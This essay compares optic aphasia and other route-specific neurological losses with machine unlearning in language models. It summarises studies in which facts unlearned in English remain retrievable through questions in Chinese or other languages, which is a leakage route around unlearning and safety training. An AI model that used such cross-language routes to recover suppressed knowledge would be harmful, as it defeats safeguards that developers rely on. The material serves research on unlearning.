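# Knowledge lost by one route only: optic aphasia, bilingual aphasia and unlearning in language models

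## What it means to lose knowledge by one route only

Some people with brain damage cannot name a hammer when they see it but can name it at once when they hold it. Carl Samuel Freund named this rare disorder optic aphasia in 1889. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2024) describes an 81-year-old woman who, after a stroke, named 12 of 25 objects by sight and 22 of the same 25 by touch. When she was shown a hammer, she said it was "used to sharpen the pencils".

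Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can behave in a similar way. Developers sometimes train a model further to stop it from giving out certain information, but it may still do so when asked in another language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught a model invented facts in five languages and then trained it, in English only, to stop answering questions about some of them. Its score on those facts fell from 95 to about 7 out of 100 in English, but only from 100 to about 92 in Chinese.

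The second test shows that the knowledge has not gone, or at least that "gone" is too simple a description, although anyone who tested only by sight, or only in English, would conclude that it had. The test does not show what went wrong instead, or whether the brain and the program failed in the same way.

### Routes, stores and the table

A route is a way of asking paired with a way of answering. For example, one route is showing someone a hammer and asking her to name it. Putting the hammer in her hand and asking for its name is another, and so is asking a question in Chinese and getting the answer in Chinese. The store is whatever in the brain or the model holds the knowledge, as distinct from the means of reaching it. The term does not imply that the knowledge sits in one place, which is disputed. A loss is route-specific if performance on the same knowledge falls by some routes but falls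 much less, or not at all, by others that also worked before.

Such losses are easier to see in a table with ways of asking as rows and ways of answering as columns. Each cell represents one route, and a tester can record a score in it.

| Way of asking | Answer by saying the name | Answer by miming the use |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Name a hammer on the table | Mime hammering after looking at it |
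| Touch | Name a hammer felt behind a screen | Mime hammering after feeling it |
| Spoken description | Name "a tool for driving in nails" | Mime hammering after hearing the description |

Blindness removes the top row, since a blind person can neither name nor mime a hammer held up in front of her, though she can do both once she touches it. Loss of speech removes a column. A person who can no longer control the muscles of speech cannot name anything, however the tester asks, but she can still show with her hands what a hammer is for.

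If the knowledge itself is lost, every cell fails. Something close to this happens in semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease. *Frontotemporal dementias*, a 2010 review, locates the deficit in an "amodal" store, one that belongs to no single sense. Patients fall back on words like "thing", and may call a zebra a horse. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* argues that "anomia", the term for trouble finding words, is the wrong label for damage to the conceptual system, because such damage impairs not only naming but also the understanding of spoken and written words and the recognition and use of objects.

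None of this fits a person who fails only when she has to name what she sees. She sees a hammer well enough to mime using it and speaks well enough to name it when she feels it, so she plainly still knows something about hammers.

Clinicians use the rows this way. *A selective deficit in imageable concepts* tested whether its patient, Nissim, had trouble naming only what he saw. He closed his eyes and was handed seven everyday objects, including a spoon, a key and a toothbrush. He named only one, so his difficulty wasn't limited to things he saw.

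The table above can distinguish two disorders only if their entries differ. A person with associative visual agnosia sees an object's shape well enough to copy a drawing of it, but cannot recognise the object. Her entries would match those of a blind person unless the table had a third column for copying.

For a language model, the rows are the languages or formats of the question, and the columns are those of the answer. Most experimenters ask and score in the same language, which can mislead them. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented personal details in five languages, then used only English examples to make it forget some of them. Afterwards the model replied to English questions in Chinese, and the content suggested that it still had the details. Yet it scored zero against the expected English answers, which would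 count as perfect forgetting. The language of the answer can also matter before any unlearning. Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in English and questioned it in German. It scored 61 points higher when they told it to reply in English rather than German. The model could understand the German question and retrieve the fact, but mostly could not express the answer in German.

### Dissociations

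In a dissociation, one ability is impaired while another is spared in the same patient or model. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, a 2020 study of two such patients, uses the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's definition of a classical dissociation, in which a patient is impaired on task X but not on task Y. It adds a requirement from Crawford and colleagues that testers compare the gap between the patient's two scores with the gaps that healthy people show. Without that comparison, a patient who scores just below the cut-off on one test and just above it on the other would count as having a dissociation.

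Many real cases are less clear-cut. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* also uses the category of strong dissociation, in which a patient does badly on both tasks but the gap between them is significantly larger than in healthy people. Route-specific loss, as defined above, includes both kinds of dissociation, because unlearning in one language usually does some harm in the others.

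A single dissociation, in which a patient fails task X but not task Y, may occur only because X is harder and suffers first from any damage. To rule this out, researchers look for a patient with the opposite pattern. *Sensory Agnosias* (2011), a textbook chapter, describes people who cannot recognise objects by feel although their sense of touch is normal or nearly so. If some patients cannot recognise objects by sight but can by touch, and others show the reverse, difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns. Researchers call such a pair a double dissociation and usually infer that the two functions are to some degree independent.

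*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* points out that that inference traditionally rests on the assumption that the mind consists of modules, which many researchers have attacked. The assumption is even harder to take for granted in a language model, whose designers do not normally build separate parts for separate languages or subjects.

### From the seen hammer to the spoken word

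Brain damage can disrupt picture naming at several points. *Development of a categorical naming test in Korean* lists four steps in naming: recognising the thing seen, reaching its meaning, finding the word form, and planning and making the movements of speech. For the disorders discussed here, it helps to divide the first step in two.

In visual analysis, the brain works out edges, colours and depths and groups them into a shape. *Sensory Agnosias* describes Mr S., a 24-year-old man with carbon monoxide poisoning, in whom this stage had failed. He could detect differences in brightness, colour and movement, but could not tell a square from a rectangle of the same area that was four times as tall as it was wide.

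The brain then has to match the shape to a stored description of how things of that kind look from any angle. This is why people recognise a bowl from the side or from below. In a common test of this step, the patient sees drawings of real animals mixed with impossible ones, such as a half-camel, half-giraffe, and says which are real, without having to name any of them.

Semantic knowledge comes next. It is the general knowledge of what a thing is, what it is for and what belongs with it. An examiner may test it from sight by showing a picture of a pyramid above two others, one of them a palm tree, and asking which of the two goes with the pyramid. The correct answer is the palm tree. Touch and spoken descriptions also lead to semantic knowledge, each by its own path.

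The speaker uses the meaning to find the word form, the sounds that make up "hammer". People with damage at this step recognise the object and understand the word when others use it, but cannot find the word themselves. In the last step, speech, the speaker plans and carries out the movements. In apraxia of speech the planning fails, so the speaker has the word but cannot produce it properly.

The sequence is a simplification, because the stages overlap and influence one another, but it can still help locate a naming problem. Naming by touch requires semantic knowledge, the word form and speech, but not visual analysis or the stored visual shape. If a patient can name an object by touch but not by sight, this suggests a problem in one of the two visual stages. But patients with optic aphasia appear to complete both stages and seem to understand what the object is. Each stage seems intact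 when tested separately, yet they still can't name the object by sight.

### What training changes in a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Xiang and colleagues' main experiments, has about seven billion weights.

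A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every piece of the text, transforms the lists with its own weights and passes them to the next layer. The model has no entry for a fact that an engineer could look up and delete. The layers do seem to divide the work roughly. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first layers deal mainly with the surface of the input, the middle ones with meaning in a form largely common to all languages, and the last ones with putting the result into a particular language. This order resembles the stages of naming, but it is a coarse tendency, and nobody has found boundaries between the layers as sharp as those in a diagram of naming.

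Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, often questions *x* with correct answers *y*. For each example the software computes a loss,

loss = −log p(*y* | *x*),

where p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and if it is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. The software then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and does this over and over. Because the same weights serve many purposes, lessons about one thing can alter answers about another.

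Unlearning is further training meant to remove the content of one set of examples, the forget set, while keeping the content of another, the retain set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the traditional ideal as a model that behaves like one trained from the start without the forget set. Since training from the start costs too much, developers usually fine-tune the existing model with a loss that discourages correct answers on the forget set and preserves them on the retain set. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data unlearning, which targets particular data such as facts about a private person, from concept unlearning, which targets something as broad as a stereotype.

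Unlearning can fail in two ways, which *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls under-forgetting and over-forgetting. Under-forgetting means the knowledge can still be retrieved with a reworded or indirect question. Over-forgetting means the model loses unrelated knowledge too. Over-forgetting is hard to check because the model should keep every fact outside the target, and no retain set can list them all.

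Safety training, unlike unlearning, aims to make a model refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a poison. It does not aim to remove the chemistry behind the answer. Ideal safety training would make the model refuse every harmful request while leaving its knowledge intact. After ideal unlearning, the model would have no need to refuse because it would lack the knowledge to answer.

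Removing knowledge and blocking its expression can be hard to tell apart from outside, and in practice the methods overlap. In their main experiments, Xiang and colleagues trained the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" over the true answer. Their goal was to remove knowledge, but the training targeted the model's replies. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, sorts them by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only to keep it from coming out. It regards the second kind as more practical, since complete and irreversible removal is hard to guarantee. Sorting by intention is sensible because finding out what a method has actually done to the stored knowledge takes experiments.

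### The route must have worked before

Nobody can lose what they never had. A claim of loss by some route therefore needs evidence that the route once worked.

Evidence that a patient once knew a word is nearly always indirect, because hardly anyone takes a naming test before a stroke. Clinicians rely on the scores of healthy people and on what they can learn about the patient's earlier life. This is reliable enough for naming a hammer in one's mother tongue, but much less so for a second language, where a patient who cannot find the word may never have known it.

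Experimenters can test a model both before and after unlearning, and they need the first test to interpret the second. Xiang and colleagues taught one version of their model the invented facts in English only. Before any unlearning, it scored 93 in English, 14 in Chinese and 10 in Turkish. Unlearning in English then lowered the English score by 90 points and the Chinese score by 4, to about 10. Because the model could barely answer in Chinese to begin with, the small drop doesn't show that the facts survived there, and the low final score doesn't show that unlearning erased them. The version taught in all five languages scored 100 in Chinese before unlearning, so the 92 points that remained afterwards do count as knowledge that English questions no longer reached.

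## Optic aphasia: patients who cannot name what they see

A patient has optic aphasia if she often fails to name things she sees, names them normally, or much better, when she feels them or hears them described, and recognises them by sight. She can show that she recognises them without naming them, for instance by miming their use or putting pictures of related things together.

If she failed the second condition, she would more likely have a general anomia. If she failed the third, she might have associative visual agnosia or simply see badly. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because the examiner has to find out what a person knows about a hammer without relying on the word "hammer". Most of the disagreement about optic aphasia, including whether it is a separate disorder, is about how well these patients recognise what they see.

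### From Freund to Beauvois

Freund presented his cases in a talk in Breslau on 23 February 1888, a year before he published the paper that gave the disorder its name. *On Optic Aphasia and Visual Agnosia* (Erstfeld, Davidoff and colleagues, 1991), a translation of that paper, notes that the first printed report of the talk was titled "Some borderline cases between aphasia and agnosia". "Agnosia" here translates *Seelenblindheit*, or mind-blindness. According to *Sensory Agnosias*, Munk had used the German word in 1881 for dogs that, after damage towards the back of the brain, walked about without bumping into anything but did not recognise food.

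*On Aphasia* (Freud, 1953), the English translation of a book Sigmund Freud published in 1891, describes a patient who looked at a candlestick and called it "spectacles". Looking again, he said it was for putting on, a top hat, and then "a stearin light" (stearin is a candle material). When he closed his eyes and held it, he quickly found the right name.

His problems went beyond naming what he saw. His spontaneous speech was also poor, he later stopped understanding spoken words, and the post-mortem showed damage to the speech area as well as the visual one. Freud thought Freund had conflated two problems: a failure to recognise the object, for which Freud proposed the word "agnosia", and a failure to connect the object with its word.

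In 1890 Lissauer described associative visual agnosia, in which the patient can still identify and name objects by touch. He contrasted it with apperceptive agnosia, in which the patient cannot even copy what she sees. Lissauer thought that recognising a violin meant calling up its sound, weight, feel and use all at once. If he was right, a person could also partly recognise a violin by calling up only some of these. His patient often gave the names of related things and repeated earlier answers, as patients with optic aphasia do, so even the case that defined associative agnosia may have been a mixture of agnosia and optic aphasia.

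Jules F, whom Lhermitte and Beauvois described in 1973, is still one of the most thoroughly studied patients with optic aphasia. After a stroke at the back of the left hemisphere, he misnamed 35 of 130 things he saw, but only 11 of 120 he felt, 1 of 25 he heard and 5 of 125 the examiners described to him. When he misnamed a picture, the examiners asked him to draw what he had seen, and he always drew the right thing recognisably. On one trial, having seen a house earlier, he called a tree a house with a straw roof. He then drew a tree while insisting that he was drawing a straw roof.

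Whenever the patient mimed using an object in a picture, he did it correctly, even if he got the name wrong. For example, he called a picture of a boot a hat, but pretended to pull on a boot. If he had mistaken the boot for a hat, he would presumably have reached for his head.

Even so, Beauvois (1982) wrote in *Optic Aphasia* that the syndrome's existence had been "continually questioned" since Freund's paper. She reported more evidence for it, along with similar disorders of other senses, such as a tactile aphasia. She also proposed defining optic aphasia more narrowly, as a disturbance between "visual semantics" and "verbal semantics", two bodies of knowledge that both still work normally. Her definition includes a theory of the cause, so a patient who met all three conditions for some other reason would not have optic aphasia in her sense. Later case reports have generally kept to the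 three conditions, which leave the cause open.

### Patient AA, test by test

Veronelli and colleagues tested each step of naming in AA, the woman who said that a hammer was for sharpening pencils. She named 12 of 25 objects by sight. In a later session, she felt the same objects with her left hand, out of sight, and named 22. Because the objects were the same, the difference can't be explained by one test having objects with easier names. She also gave the right word for 36 of 38 spoken definitions, a normal score. She therefore clearly met the first two conditions.

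Her early vision was mostly sound. She judged length, size and orientation within the normal range. She did worse at picking out overlapping drawings and at copying figures, but the stroke had blinded her to the right half of the scene, and she tended to neglect or distort things on that side. She could also match what she saw to a stored shape. In the test with real and impossible animals, she judged 30 of 34 drawings correctly, above the normal cut-off of 28. Ten healthy people recognised everything she drew from memory, except that one of them failed to recognise a glass.

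The evidence that she also knew what the objects were is more mixed. The examiner named three categories, animals, vegetables and tools, and she sorted 32 pictures into them one at a time without a mistake. This shows only that she could get coarse knowledge of meaning from sight, since someone could put a hammer among the tools without knowing which tool it was. She also gave the usual colour of all 40 things in a set of black-and-white drawings. That would be better evidence, because giving the usual colour of a fire engine requires knowing that it is a fire engine. However, Veronelli and colleagues also treat this test as one of reaching visual knowledge from words, so it is unclear how much she relied on the drawings.

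AA mimed the use of only 7 of 15 objects that she saw, but she mimed all 15 when the examiner asked her in words, as in "show me how to use a hammer". She had some apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out gestures, but this cannot explain the gap because she scored perfectly on spoken requests. By sight, she mimed 47% of objects and named 48%. In a table of routes like the one for the hammer, AA would therefore be weak in the whole row for sight, not only in the cell for naming. That pattern looks more like agnosia than optic aphasia.

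She also did poorly at matching related pictures. She got 35 of 52 right in the test with the pyramid and the palm tree, where guessing would give 26, and 41 of 76 in a similar test, where guessing would give 38. Gerlach and Robotham have proposed a diagnostic rule by which failure to match related drawings points to agnosia.

Veronelli and colleagues attribute her errors to her loss of vision on the right. In the 76-item test, she chose the left-hand picture in 28 of the 38 trials in which it was correct and in 25 of the 38 in which it was wrong, making 35 errors in all. The side therefore affected her choice far more than the meaning did. This is a good reason not to count the test against her, but it is no evidence that she understood the pictures. Placing the two pictures one above the other, on her good side, would have made the test much more informative.

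They also suggest that healthy people solve such puzzles partly in words. Someone who sees a pyramid may think "Egypt" and then think of palm trees. A patient who cannot get from pictures to words would lose this help and do worse, even if she understood both pictures.

### Other patients

JB, whom Riddoch and Humphreys described in 1987, fits the textbook pattern better. *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics* (McGuire and Plaut, 1997) reports that he scored 46% in naming objects he saw, 75% in miming their use and 75% in naming objects he felt. He therefore failed a quarter of the time even at the two tasks he was supposed to be able to do. McGuire and Plaut point out that this is typical, and that miming and naming by touch are usually impaired too, though less than naming by sight. When descriptions of optic aphasia call an ability "spared", they nearly always mean that it is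 much less impaired.

*Preserved object recognition and reading comprehension in optic aphasia* (Coslett and Saffran, 1989) describes EM, a patient who knew what objects were but could not name them, and who understood written words but could not read them aloud. The evidence was that EM did well at sorting pictures and matching related ones. EM's gestures alone would have suggested a failure to recognise the objects, because EM insisted on naming each object first and then mimed whatever the wrong name stood for.

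Kwon and Lee's *Optic Aphasia* describes KD, a 79-year-old man who had had a stroke nine years before. He named none of the 60 pictures in a standard test, but scored 35 out of 60 when he heard descriptions, about average for healthy people. By touch he named 19 of 20 objects, and his one mistake was to call a ruler a thermometer. He could not mime how to use objects he saw, and after failing on two he kept saying "I don't know". Yet he used objects normally in daily life and could point to them when he heard their names.

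*Cognitive deficits associated with optic aphasia* (Rodrigues, Adda and colleagues, 2008) describes AMB, a 52-year-old truck driver who named 25 of 60 pictures but all 15 objects presented by touch.

| Patient | Named by sight | Named by touch | Named from a description | Mimed by sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jules F | 95 of 130 | 109 of 120 | 120 of 125 | No errors when he mimed |
| JB | 46% | 75% | – | 75% |
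| AA | 12 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 36 of 38 | 7 of 15 |
| KD | 0 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 35 of 60 | Gave up after two failures |
| AMB | 25 of 60 | 15 of 15 | – | – |

The examiners used different objects and pictures, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But every patient does better by touch than by sight, while miming ranges from no errors to complete failure.

Even good miming is not perfect evidence of recognition. The gestures for a sock and a shoe are almost the same, so a patient who mistook one for the other would still pass. Pointing to a picture on hearing its name is easier still, because the patient chooses from only a few pictures, while naming a picture means choosing from all the words she knows. Jules F was good at pointing, but when the examiners left out the right picture, he pointed to a related one and apparently did not notice that the right one was missing.

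### The mistakes they make

Patients with optic aphasia mostly produce the names of related things, such as "cigarette lighter" for a lamp. They also repeat earlier answers, which neurologists call perseveration. They seldom confuse things that merely look alike.

AA made 13 errors in naming real objects by sight, and 10 of them were perseverations. The fifth object was a pencil sharpener, which she named correctly. After that, she gave the same name to a pair of tweezers and a battery, and called a bottle opener a "blade for sharpening pencils". She called an old public telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past". As Veronelli and colleagues remark, the words "of the past" suggest that she knew the token was out of date. Her answer seems to have combined the name of the earlier object with knowledge of the new one.

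Jules F did much the same with a medieval crown. Having just named a basket correctly, he described the crown as a basket with four feet, then with four crossed hoops, before admitting that it might be a very fancy hat. Given enough time, he often reached the right word, as when he called a grasshopper "a cricket, not a cricket, a grasshopper". He could keep trying long after a briefly shown picture had disappeared, so evidently he had seen enough of it and the slow step came afterwards.

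### Where the damage is

The left occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, receives visual input from the right half of the scene, and the right occipital lobe receives input from the left half. Patients with optic aphasia have usually had a stroke in the territory of the left posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the left occipital lobe and the underside of the adjacent temporal lobe. Most therefore cannot see the right half of the scene, which is called right hemianopia. Nearly all also have trouble reading.

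Their remaining vision reaches the right hemisphere, but in most people the speech areas are in the left. Visual information normally crosses between the hemispheres through the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum, which is the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins them. Freund already suspected that damage there cut off the healthy right occipital lobe from the language areas. This would explain why AA could name things she felt with her left hand. Sensation from that hand also goes first to the right hemisphere, but it can cross further forward, where her corpus callosum was intact.

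Veronelli and colleagues found that AA's stroke had damaged the middle and lower parts of the splenium. To see which other connections it might have cut, they placed the outline of the damage on brain scans of 100 healthy people and traced the fibres passing through it. They estimated that the damaged area had lost its links to both the right occipital lobe and the language areas on the left. This method assumes that AA's brain was wired like the volunteers' brains, since nobody traced her own fibres.

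KD's scan also showed damage to part of the splenium. AMB's scan did not, although he had a stroke in the same artery. Rodrigues and colleagues still diagnosed optic aphasia, and they mention similar published cases. Either AMB's scan missed the damage, or a patient can have optic aphasia without it.

The site of the damage is not enough for a diagnosis. Strokes that look alike on a scan may leave one patient with only the loss of half the visual field, another with that loss and a reading disorder, a third with optic aphasia and a fourth with agnosia.

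### Telling it from anomia and agnosia

Anomia is the easier of the two to exclude, if the patient's naming is also tested by touch or description. AMB's doctors first suspected anomia but dropped the idea when he named everything he touched. KD's results on a standard language battery fit the profile of anomic aphasia, and only further tests showed that his difficulty was confined to what he saw.

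Associative agnosia is much harder to exclude, because agnosic patients also name things by touch. Rodrigues and colleagues list four signs of optic aphasia that help:

- The patient can show by gesture that she recognises an object.
- Her wrong names are related in meaning to the right ones.
- She does no better with real objects than with drawings.
- She manages normally in daily life.

Agnosic patients tend to differ on all four. They are more likely to confuse things that look alike. They identify real objects better than photographs, and photographs better than line drawings. They may have trouble with everyday objects and familiar places at home. When they copy a drawing, they may reproduce what is on the paper without knowing what it shows. *Sensory Agnosias* includes a patient's copy of a drawing of a carrot with a stray line through it. The patient copied the line as if it were part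 of the carrot.

AA and KD both lack the first of these signs, and Kwon and Lee add that many other patients diagnosed with optic aphasia mimed very poorly. If clinicians required all four signs, the diagnosis would be even rarer.

### One disorder or two?

Some neurologists have concluded that optic aphasia and associative agnosia differ only in degree. In *Associative agnosia and optic aphasia* (1997), De Renzi and Saetti argue that patients with either disorder have trouble getting from the shape of a seen object to its meaning in the left hemisphere, but vary in how far the right hemisphere's own store of meanings can make up for this. Patients will seem to have optic aphasia if that store is large and agnosia if it is small, even if their strokes were almost identical. De Renzi took a similar view in a review, *Disorders of visual recognition* (2000), but still defined the two disorders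 separately.

Several kinds of evidence support them. Some patients move from one diagnosis to the other, such as one cited by Kwon and Lee who began with associative agnosia and later had optic aphasia. In another patient, a minor change of task turned one disorder into the other, and that patient named tools better when someone was using them than when they lay still.

A single patient can also show the whole range at once. Iorio, Falanga and colleagues (1992), in *Visual Associative Agnosia and Optic Aphasia*, tested a man who completely failed to recognise some objects, knew a little about others, and lacked only the name for still others. He would be hard to place on either side of a sharp boundary between agnosia and optic aphasia.

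Finer tests of meaning often reveal gaps as well. The patient in *Optic aphasia with pure alexia* (1998), by Chanoine and colleagues, could match an envelope with a stamp when the other choices were a cube and some stairs, but could only guess whether a palm tree or a fir tree belonged with a pyramid. Chanoine and colleagues conclude that the disorder may be a mild form of agnosia. Luzzatti's patient AB, in *Visuoverbal Disconnection and Its Anatomical Constraints in Optic Aphasia* (1996), also had trouble categorising pictures and saying which things went together, despite a diagnosis of optic aphasia.

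Those who think there are two disorders can answer some of this. Hard matching tests may be unfair, because people who can put the pictures into words have an advantage, and a wrong name that keeps coming to mind could mislead a patient who understands the pictures. This reply is plausible for AA, but it could excuse almost any failure on a difficult test. It would be more convincing if healthy people did worse on the same tests when they were prevented from using words.

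A change in diagnosis from agnosia to optic aphasia does not necessarily mean that optic aphasia is a mild form of agnosia. A stroke may damage both recognition and the path from meaning to words, and the two may recover at different speeds. If recognition recovered first, the patient's diagnosis would change in this way even if optic aphasia were a separate disorder.

Larrabee, Levin and colleagues (1985), in *Visual agnosia contrasted with visual-verbal disconnection*, compared two patients who both had trouble naming objects and pictures. One could match colours to objects and recognise mimed actions, and the other could not. Patients with similar naming problems can therefore differ greatly in how well they recognise what they see. This result is also compatible with De Renzi and Saetti's account, because two people at different points on one scale could produce it.

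The pattern of errors is more of a problem for the idea that optic aphasia and agnosia differ only in severity. Patients with optic aphasia repeat themselves more and make more errors of meaning than agnosic patients do, but both symptoms would be weaker if optic aphasia were mild agnosia. When the two groups are about equally bad at naming, agnosic patients still have much more trouble with poor drawings. Severity alone cannot produce these differences, though they are tendencies across a small number of published cases, and examiners rarely gave both kinds of patient the same tests.

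According to Veronelli and colleagues, Schnider and colleagues proposed in 1994 that optic aphasia differs anatomically from agnosia: it requires extensive damage to the splenium, while in agnosia some of the splenium's fibres still work. Surprisingly, this means that the larger injury causes the milder disorder. Schnider and colleagues explained that a complete cut frees the right hemisphere to interpret what it sees by itself, whereas a partial connection leaves the damaged left hemisphere in charge. AA fits this proposal, but AMB, who has no visible damage to the splenium, does not. Even a reliable difference in the splenium would not refute De Renzi and Saetti, because damage there could be one of the things that determine how much the right hemisphere contributes.

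Luzzatti, Rumiati and Ghirardi (1998), in *A functional model of visuo-verbal disconnection and the neuroanatomical constraints*, also attribute much of the variation to individual differences in the knowledge stored in the right hemisphere. If they and De Renzi and Saetti are right, two people could have the same stroke and get different diagnoses because their brains differed beforehand. This is hard to test because hardly anyone has their right-hemisphere knowledge measured before a stroke.

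On present evidence, a single scale of severity and a clean boundary between optic aphasia and agnosia both seem too simple. Kwon and Lee diagnosed KD with optic aphasia and "some mixed features" of agnosia, which is clumsy but probably right. His test results are more useful than the label his doctors preferred. He could pick the two related pictures out of three in 24 of 30 trials, but could not mime the use of any object.

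## Losses confined to reading, hearing, touch or colour

People with optic aphasia have trouble naming things they see. Other patients have losses confined to written words, heard speech, touch or colour, and a few of them have trouble with more than names. They can describe an animal when asked about it in one way but hardly know what it is when asked in another.

A patient may fail a naming test because she does not perceive the input properly, because she perceives it but cannot connect it to what she knows, or because she knows what it is but cannot retrieve the word. All three problems can produce the same wrong answer, so clinicians have to check which other tasks in the table she can still do.

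| Disorder | What fails | What still works | Where the break seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure alexia | Reading | Writing, speaking, understanding speech | Disputed: perceiving letters, or getting from them to words |
| Pure word deafness | Understanding and repeating speech | Reading, writing, speaking | Perceiving speech sounds |
| Tactile agnosia | Recognising felt objects | Recognising them by sight | Perceiving shape or texture, or getting from there to knowledge |
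| Tactile aphasia | Naming felt objects | Using them correctly, naming them by sight | Getting from knowledge to the word |
| Colour anomia | Naming seen colours | Matching and sorting colours | Getting from knowledge to the word |

### Written and spoken words

In 1892 the French neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described pure alexia, in which a person can write but cannot read, not even what she has just written. She can still recognise a word if someone spells it aloud to her, so she has not forgotten its spelling or meaning.

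The usual cause of pure alexia is a stroke in the artery also involved in optic aphasia, which is why so many patients with optic aphasia have trouble reading. The classical explanation, much like Freund's for optic aphasia, is that damage to the splenium cuts the language areas off from visual information in the right hemisphere. The break can apparently also lie within the left hemisphere. One man had pure alexia after epilepsy surgery on a bundle of fibres between the occipital and temporal lobes. Two weeks later, scans showed severe degeneration of the connection to a region active during reading.

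Some researchers think that pure alexia is a problem of perception. In their view, that region handles fine detail in anything a person looks at directly, and reading suffers most because it depends so heavily on fine detail. Patients with damage there also have some trouble with faces and objects, which suggests that "pure" alexia may not be entirely limited to reading.

The loss is not always complete, either. Many patients learn to read letter by letter, taking up to three more seconds for each extra letter. One patient read "8 – 6" aloud as "five minus four" but gave the answer as "two". The patient must have taken in the right digits at some level, because the answer to the misread sum would have been one. So a person can fail to read something aloud correctly and still use it to work out an answer.

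Pure word deafness is the equivalent for speech. The patient can hear, talk, read and write, but she cannot make out what people say, so she cannot understand or repeat it. Her difficulty is usually perceptual.

Other patients hear speech well enough but do not understand it. Kohn and Friedman (1986) argued that their patient HN was one of them, because he correctly spelled irregular words he heard without understanding. Nobody can work out the spelling of "cough" from its sound, so HN must have recognised the word and failed only to reach its meaning. Their other patient, LL, spelled "cough" as "coff", which suggests that he was going by sound and had not recognised the word. He might, however, have recognised it and then misspelled it.

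### Sounds, touch and colours

The clearest counterpart of optic aphasia is tactile aphasia. *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing* (Shelton and Caramazza, 1999) reviews the case of R.G., whom Beauvois and colleagues described in 1978. R.G. named 62.5% of objects by touch, 96% by sight and 98.8% by hearing. Even when unable to name objects by touch, R.G. handled and used them appropriately. That is hard to do without knowing roughly what they are, so the failure seems to come after recognition. In the table for the hammer, R.G. was weak only in the cell for naming by touch.

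In tactile agnosia, by contrast, the patient does not recognise the object she is holding. *Clinical assessment of parietal lobe function* describes it as affecting the hand opposite the damaged side of the brain, so the patient could use her other hand. Facci, Basilico and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unilateral tactile agnosia as an onset symptom of corticobasal syndrome* that neurologists traditionally distinguish patients who cannot work out an object's physical properties from those who can but do not connect them with a meaning. Diagnosis is difficult because many of these patients also have ordinary problems with sensation or movement, and because clinicians do not agree on the terms or the tests.

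A patient who seems to feel nothing useful may still get some information from touch. *Numbsense of shape, texture, and objects after left parietal infarction* describes a man who could not identify shapes, materials or everyday objects by touch after a stroke. When he had to choose from six options, he got 18 of 42 shapes and 16 of 42 materials right, while guessing would give about 7 of each. His perception was clearly impaired, so an above-chance score on a multiple-choice test does not show that a patient perceives normally.

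Denes and Semenza (1975) reported the equivalent for hearing, a patient who had trouble naming things by sound but not by sight or touch. He also had pure word deafness, so he may have had trouble perceiving the sounds. To show that only naming had failed, an examiner would need evidence that he recognised the sounds, for instance that he could match a bark to a picture of a dog.

In colour anomia, a person can sort coloured chips by shade but gives them the wrong names. They may still say correctly that bananas are yellow, since they can answer that from general knowledge without looking at anything. Beauvois and Saillant (1985) described an "optic aphasia for colours" and distinguished it from colour agnosia, in which a person has trouble processing the colours themselves. Examiners have fewer ways to test knowledge of colours than knowledge of objects. A person cannot feel or hear a colour,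 or mime its use, so the examiner can compare sight only with verbal questions.

### TOB, who lost the meaning of some spoken words

In all the naming disorders above, the patient still knows what the thing is. McCarthy and Warrington (1988) described a patient, TOB, whose knowledge itself seemed to depend on how they asked for it. They asked TOB about living things and man-made objects, giving either the spoken name or a picture. TOB did poorly with the spoken names of living things and significantly better with pictures of living things and with man-made objects in either form, according to *The relationship between naming and semantic knowledge for different categories in dementia* (Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Hodges, 1997).

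The other conditions help to rule out simpler explanations. TOB could say much more about man-made objects than about living things when given their spoken names, so a general problem with hearing words does not explain the result. TOB could also describe living things from pictures, so neither the knowledge nor the ability to put it into words was simply gone. The route from an animal's spoken name to knowledge about that animal had failed. In optic aphasia, by contrast, a person recognises a seen object but cannot find its name.

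Many people with progressive fluent aphasia, a degenerative disease that affects word-finding and comprehension while speech stays fluent, understand objects much better than words. In Japan, doctors have called the disorder Gogi, or "word-meaning", aphasia since 1943. *Gogi aphasia or semantic dementia?* (Lambon Ralph and Howard, 2000) cites a woman who said that her husband no longer understood the words "mirror" and "towel", although he dried his face and looked in the mirror every morning.

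They also describe RM, an Italian patient studied by Lauro-Grotto and colleagues. When the examiners asked her to show how to cook spaghetti, RM stared at them. When they gave her spaghetti, she fetched what she needed and acted out the whole procedure. She correctly used 48 of 56 ingredients and implements, but matched only 30 to their names, and 35 when the examiners repeated the test.

One objection is that pictures and objects reveal more than words do. A picture of a cat shows eyes, a mouth and four legs, so someone who had forgotten most of what she knew about cats could still work out that a cat is an animal, probably has fur and can move by itself. The sound of the word "cat" provides none of these clues. If TOB had partly lost the knowledge of animals, pictures might have supplied some of what was missing.

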